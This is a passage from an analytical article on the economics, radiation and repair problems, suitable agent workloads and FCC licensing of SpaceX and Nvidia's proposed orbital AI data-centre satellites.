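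TechSpot reported that experts consider the economics of orbital data centres unclear. SpaceX and Nvidia have not published a price for the satellite, but the rough calculation below, which uses hypothetical prices per kilogram, shows which costs matter.

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching a 2.1-ton satellite |
|---|---|
| $3,000 | $6.4 million |
| $1,000 | $2.1 million |
| $100 | $0.2 million |

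At the rate in Google's contract with SpaceX, 72 GPUs on the ground are worth about $7.3 million a year. If customers paid the same for GPUs in orbit, a satellite could earn back its launch cost in less than a year, even at $3,000 per kilogram.

Free sunlight saves an operator in orbit little money. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 120-kilowatt computer on the ground for a year uses about $84,000 of electricity, little more than 1% of what the GPUs earn. At $1,000 per kilogram, the launch would cost as much as 25 years of that electricity. An operator on the ground also pays for buildings, cooling and power equipment, but a satellite needs its own versions of all three. The supporters' case is therefore much stronger if power is unavailable on the ground at any price than if orbit merely has to be cheaper. Whether orbit is cheaper probably depends mostly on the cost of building the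 satellite and of losing it early.

### Radiation and repair

Charged particles in orbit can flip bits in a chip's memory and slowly damage the silicon. Nvidia addresses this with hardware that tolerates radiation and recovers after an error. There is some evidence that its ordinary designs can cope. Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 GPU in autumn 2025 and ran a version of Google's Gemini on it. Starcloud planned a second spacecraft for October 2026 with about 8 kilowatts of power, a fifteenth of AI1's average.

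Success with one GPU is little evidence that 72 can work as a single system. If radiation interrupted each GPU once every 100 days, a 72-GPU system would be interrupted about every 33 hours. When a model is spread over all 72, one error can stop the whole job. GeekRadar noted that recovery brings the computer back online but does not show how often it has to stop. Nvidia has not published an expected error rate.

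Repair is a harder problem. In Memphis, a technician can replace a failed switch or a leaking hose the same day. For orbit, SpaceX has given AI1 spare coolant pumping loops and micrometeoroid shielding, which protect the cooling system but do not replace a dead GPU. The interchangeable compute section lets SpaceX fit different computers to the same spacecraft before launch, but SpaceX has not announced a way to replace that section in orbit.

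An operator can accept some chip failures if the remaining chips keep working, so the satellite would lose capacity gradually. Forrester expected ageing satellites to add to congestion and debris. Ageing also matters commercially, because a company on the ground can put new GPUs into an old building and reuse the power and cooling, but SpaceX would have to replace the panels and radiators along with the chips.

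### Which agent work suits orbit

Splitting an agent's work between orbit and Earth should add little delay. A radio signal takes about two milliseconds to travel 600 kilometres, though the real route is longer because the signal may pass through other satellites and then cross part of a continent on the ground. The agent repairing the online shop could run on GPUs in orbit and test its code in a sandbox on Earth. If each tool call added 50 milliseconds, ten calls would add half a second, compared with the 40 seconds that one run of the shop's tests takes.

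Even a modest link could carry the text passing between a model and its sandbox, since 100,000 tokens take up less than a megabyte. Chatbots, research assistants that call search services on Earth, and coding agents with sandboxes on Earth could work over such a link.

Work that moves large files is poorly suited to orbit. On a link of one gigabit per second, the 115-gigabyte document collection that Raj and colleagues used would take about 15 minutes to upload. Sandbox images of several gigabytes would each take half a minute or more, and many agents would share the link. An operator could store common documents and software on each satellite, but would have to update every copy.

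The satellites' movement is another difficulty, because a satellite at 600 kilometres crosses the sky in minutes, while an agent may work for hours. Moving the agent to the next satellite would mean transferring its key-value cache, which can reach 11 gigabytes, or recomputing it. Leaving the agent where it is and relaying its messages through laser links would usually be easier.

Running many sandboxes in orbit looks unattractive because Kyber Galaxy has relatively few CPU cores. Its 36 Veras have 3,168 cores, which also have to keep the GPUs supplied with work, while Nvidia's Vera CPU Rack has 22,528. Nvidia and SpaceX have not announced a satellite with standalone Veras. The orbital plan is therefore not a reason to choose Vera over x86 for running agents' code.

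Satellites could generate attempts for reinforcement learning, particularly in asynchronous training, but each satellite would need the updated model. A 500-gigabyte model takes more than an hour to send at one gigabit per second, so frequent updates would need much faster links.

Nvidia promotes one job that naturally suits orbit, analyzing images from other satellites. Turning satellite data into a wildfire warning can take hours or days, according to *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026), which introduces Nvidia's software for building agents that analyze such data. An agent in orbit could examine the images, discard the cloudy ones and send down a short alert. TechSpot considered this a more concrete use than providing extra computing capacity for Earth.

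Much of this work needs far less than 72 GPUs. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 already identifies cloudy images on board, GeekRadar reported, and the satellite company Planet Labs flies small Nvidia Jetson computers on its Pelican satellites. Kyber Galaxy would be useful when an agent needs a large model or has to combine images from many satellites, which would first have to send it those images. Sending down only the results also has a drawback, because scientists often want the raw data later to check an answer or train a better model.

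### The licence for a million satellites

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies in the US, approved SpaceX's application for up to one million Starmind satellites. They may fly at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). At 120 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply their computers with 120 gigawatts. SpaceX would need about 17,000 satellites to match the two gigawatts it expects to have on the ground by the end of 2026.

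The FCC gave its approval despite opposition from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). The astronomers said they were "disheartened and dismayed", because bright satellites spoil telescope images and their radio signals can disturb radio telescopes. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, had asked for a review of launches, the atmospheric effects of old satellites burning up, and effects on the night sky. The FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

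That answer establishes who decides in this case but doesn't address the concerns. If each satellite lasted five years, a full constellation would need 200,000 replacements a year, and about 550 old satellites would have to leave orbit every day. Collisions are a greater worry in the higher orbits, where the air is so thin that a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades or much longer.

The licence also has deadlines, which stop companies from reserving frequencies they do not use. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, which leaves almost six years to spare if Musk's schedule holds. It must then reach 100,000 by November 2035, half a million by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. Going from 100,000 to half a million in three years would mean adding about 365 satellites a day. At 2.1 tons each, that would take seven or eight Starship launches daily if every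 rocket carried 100 tons.
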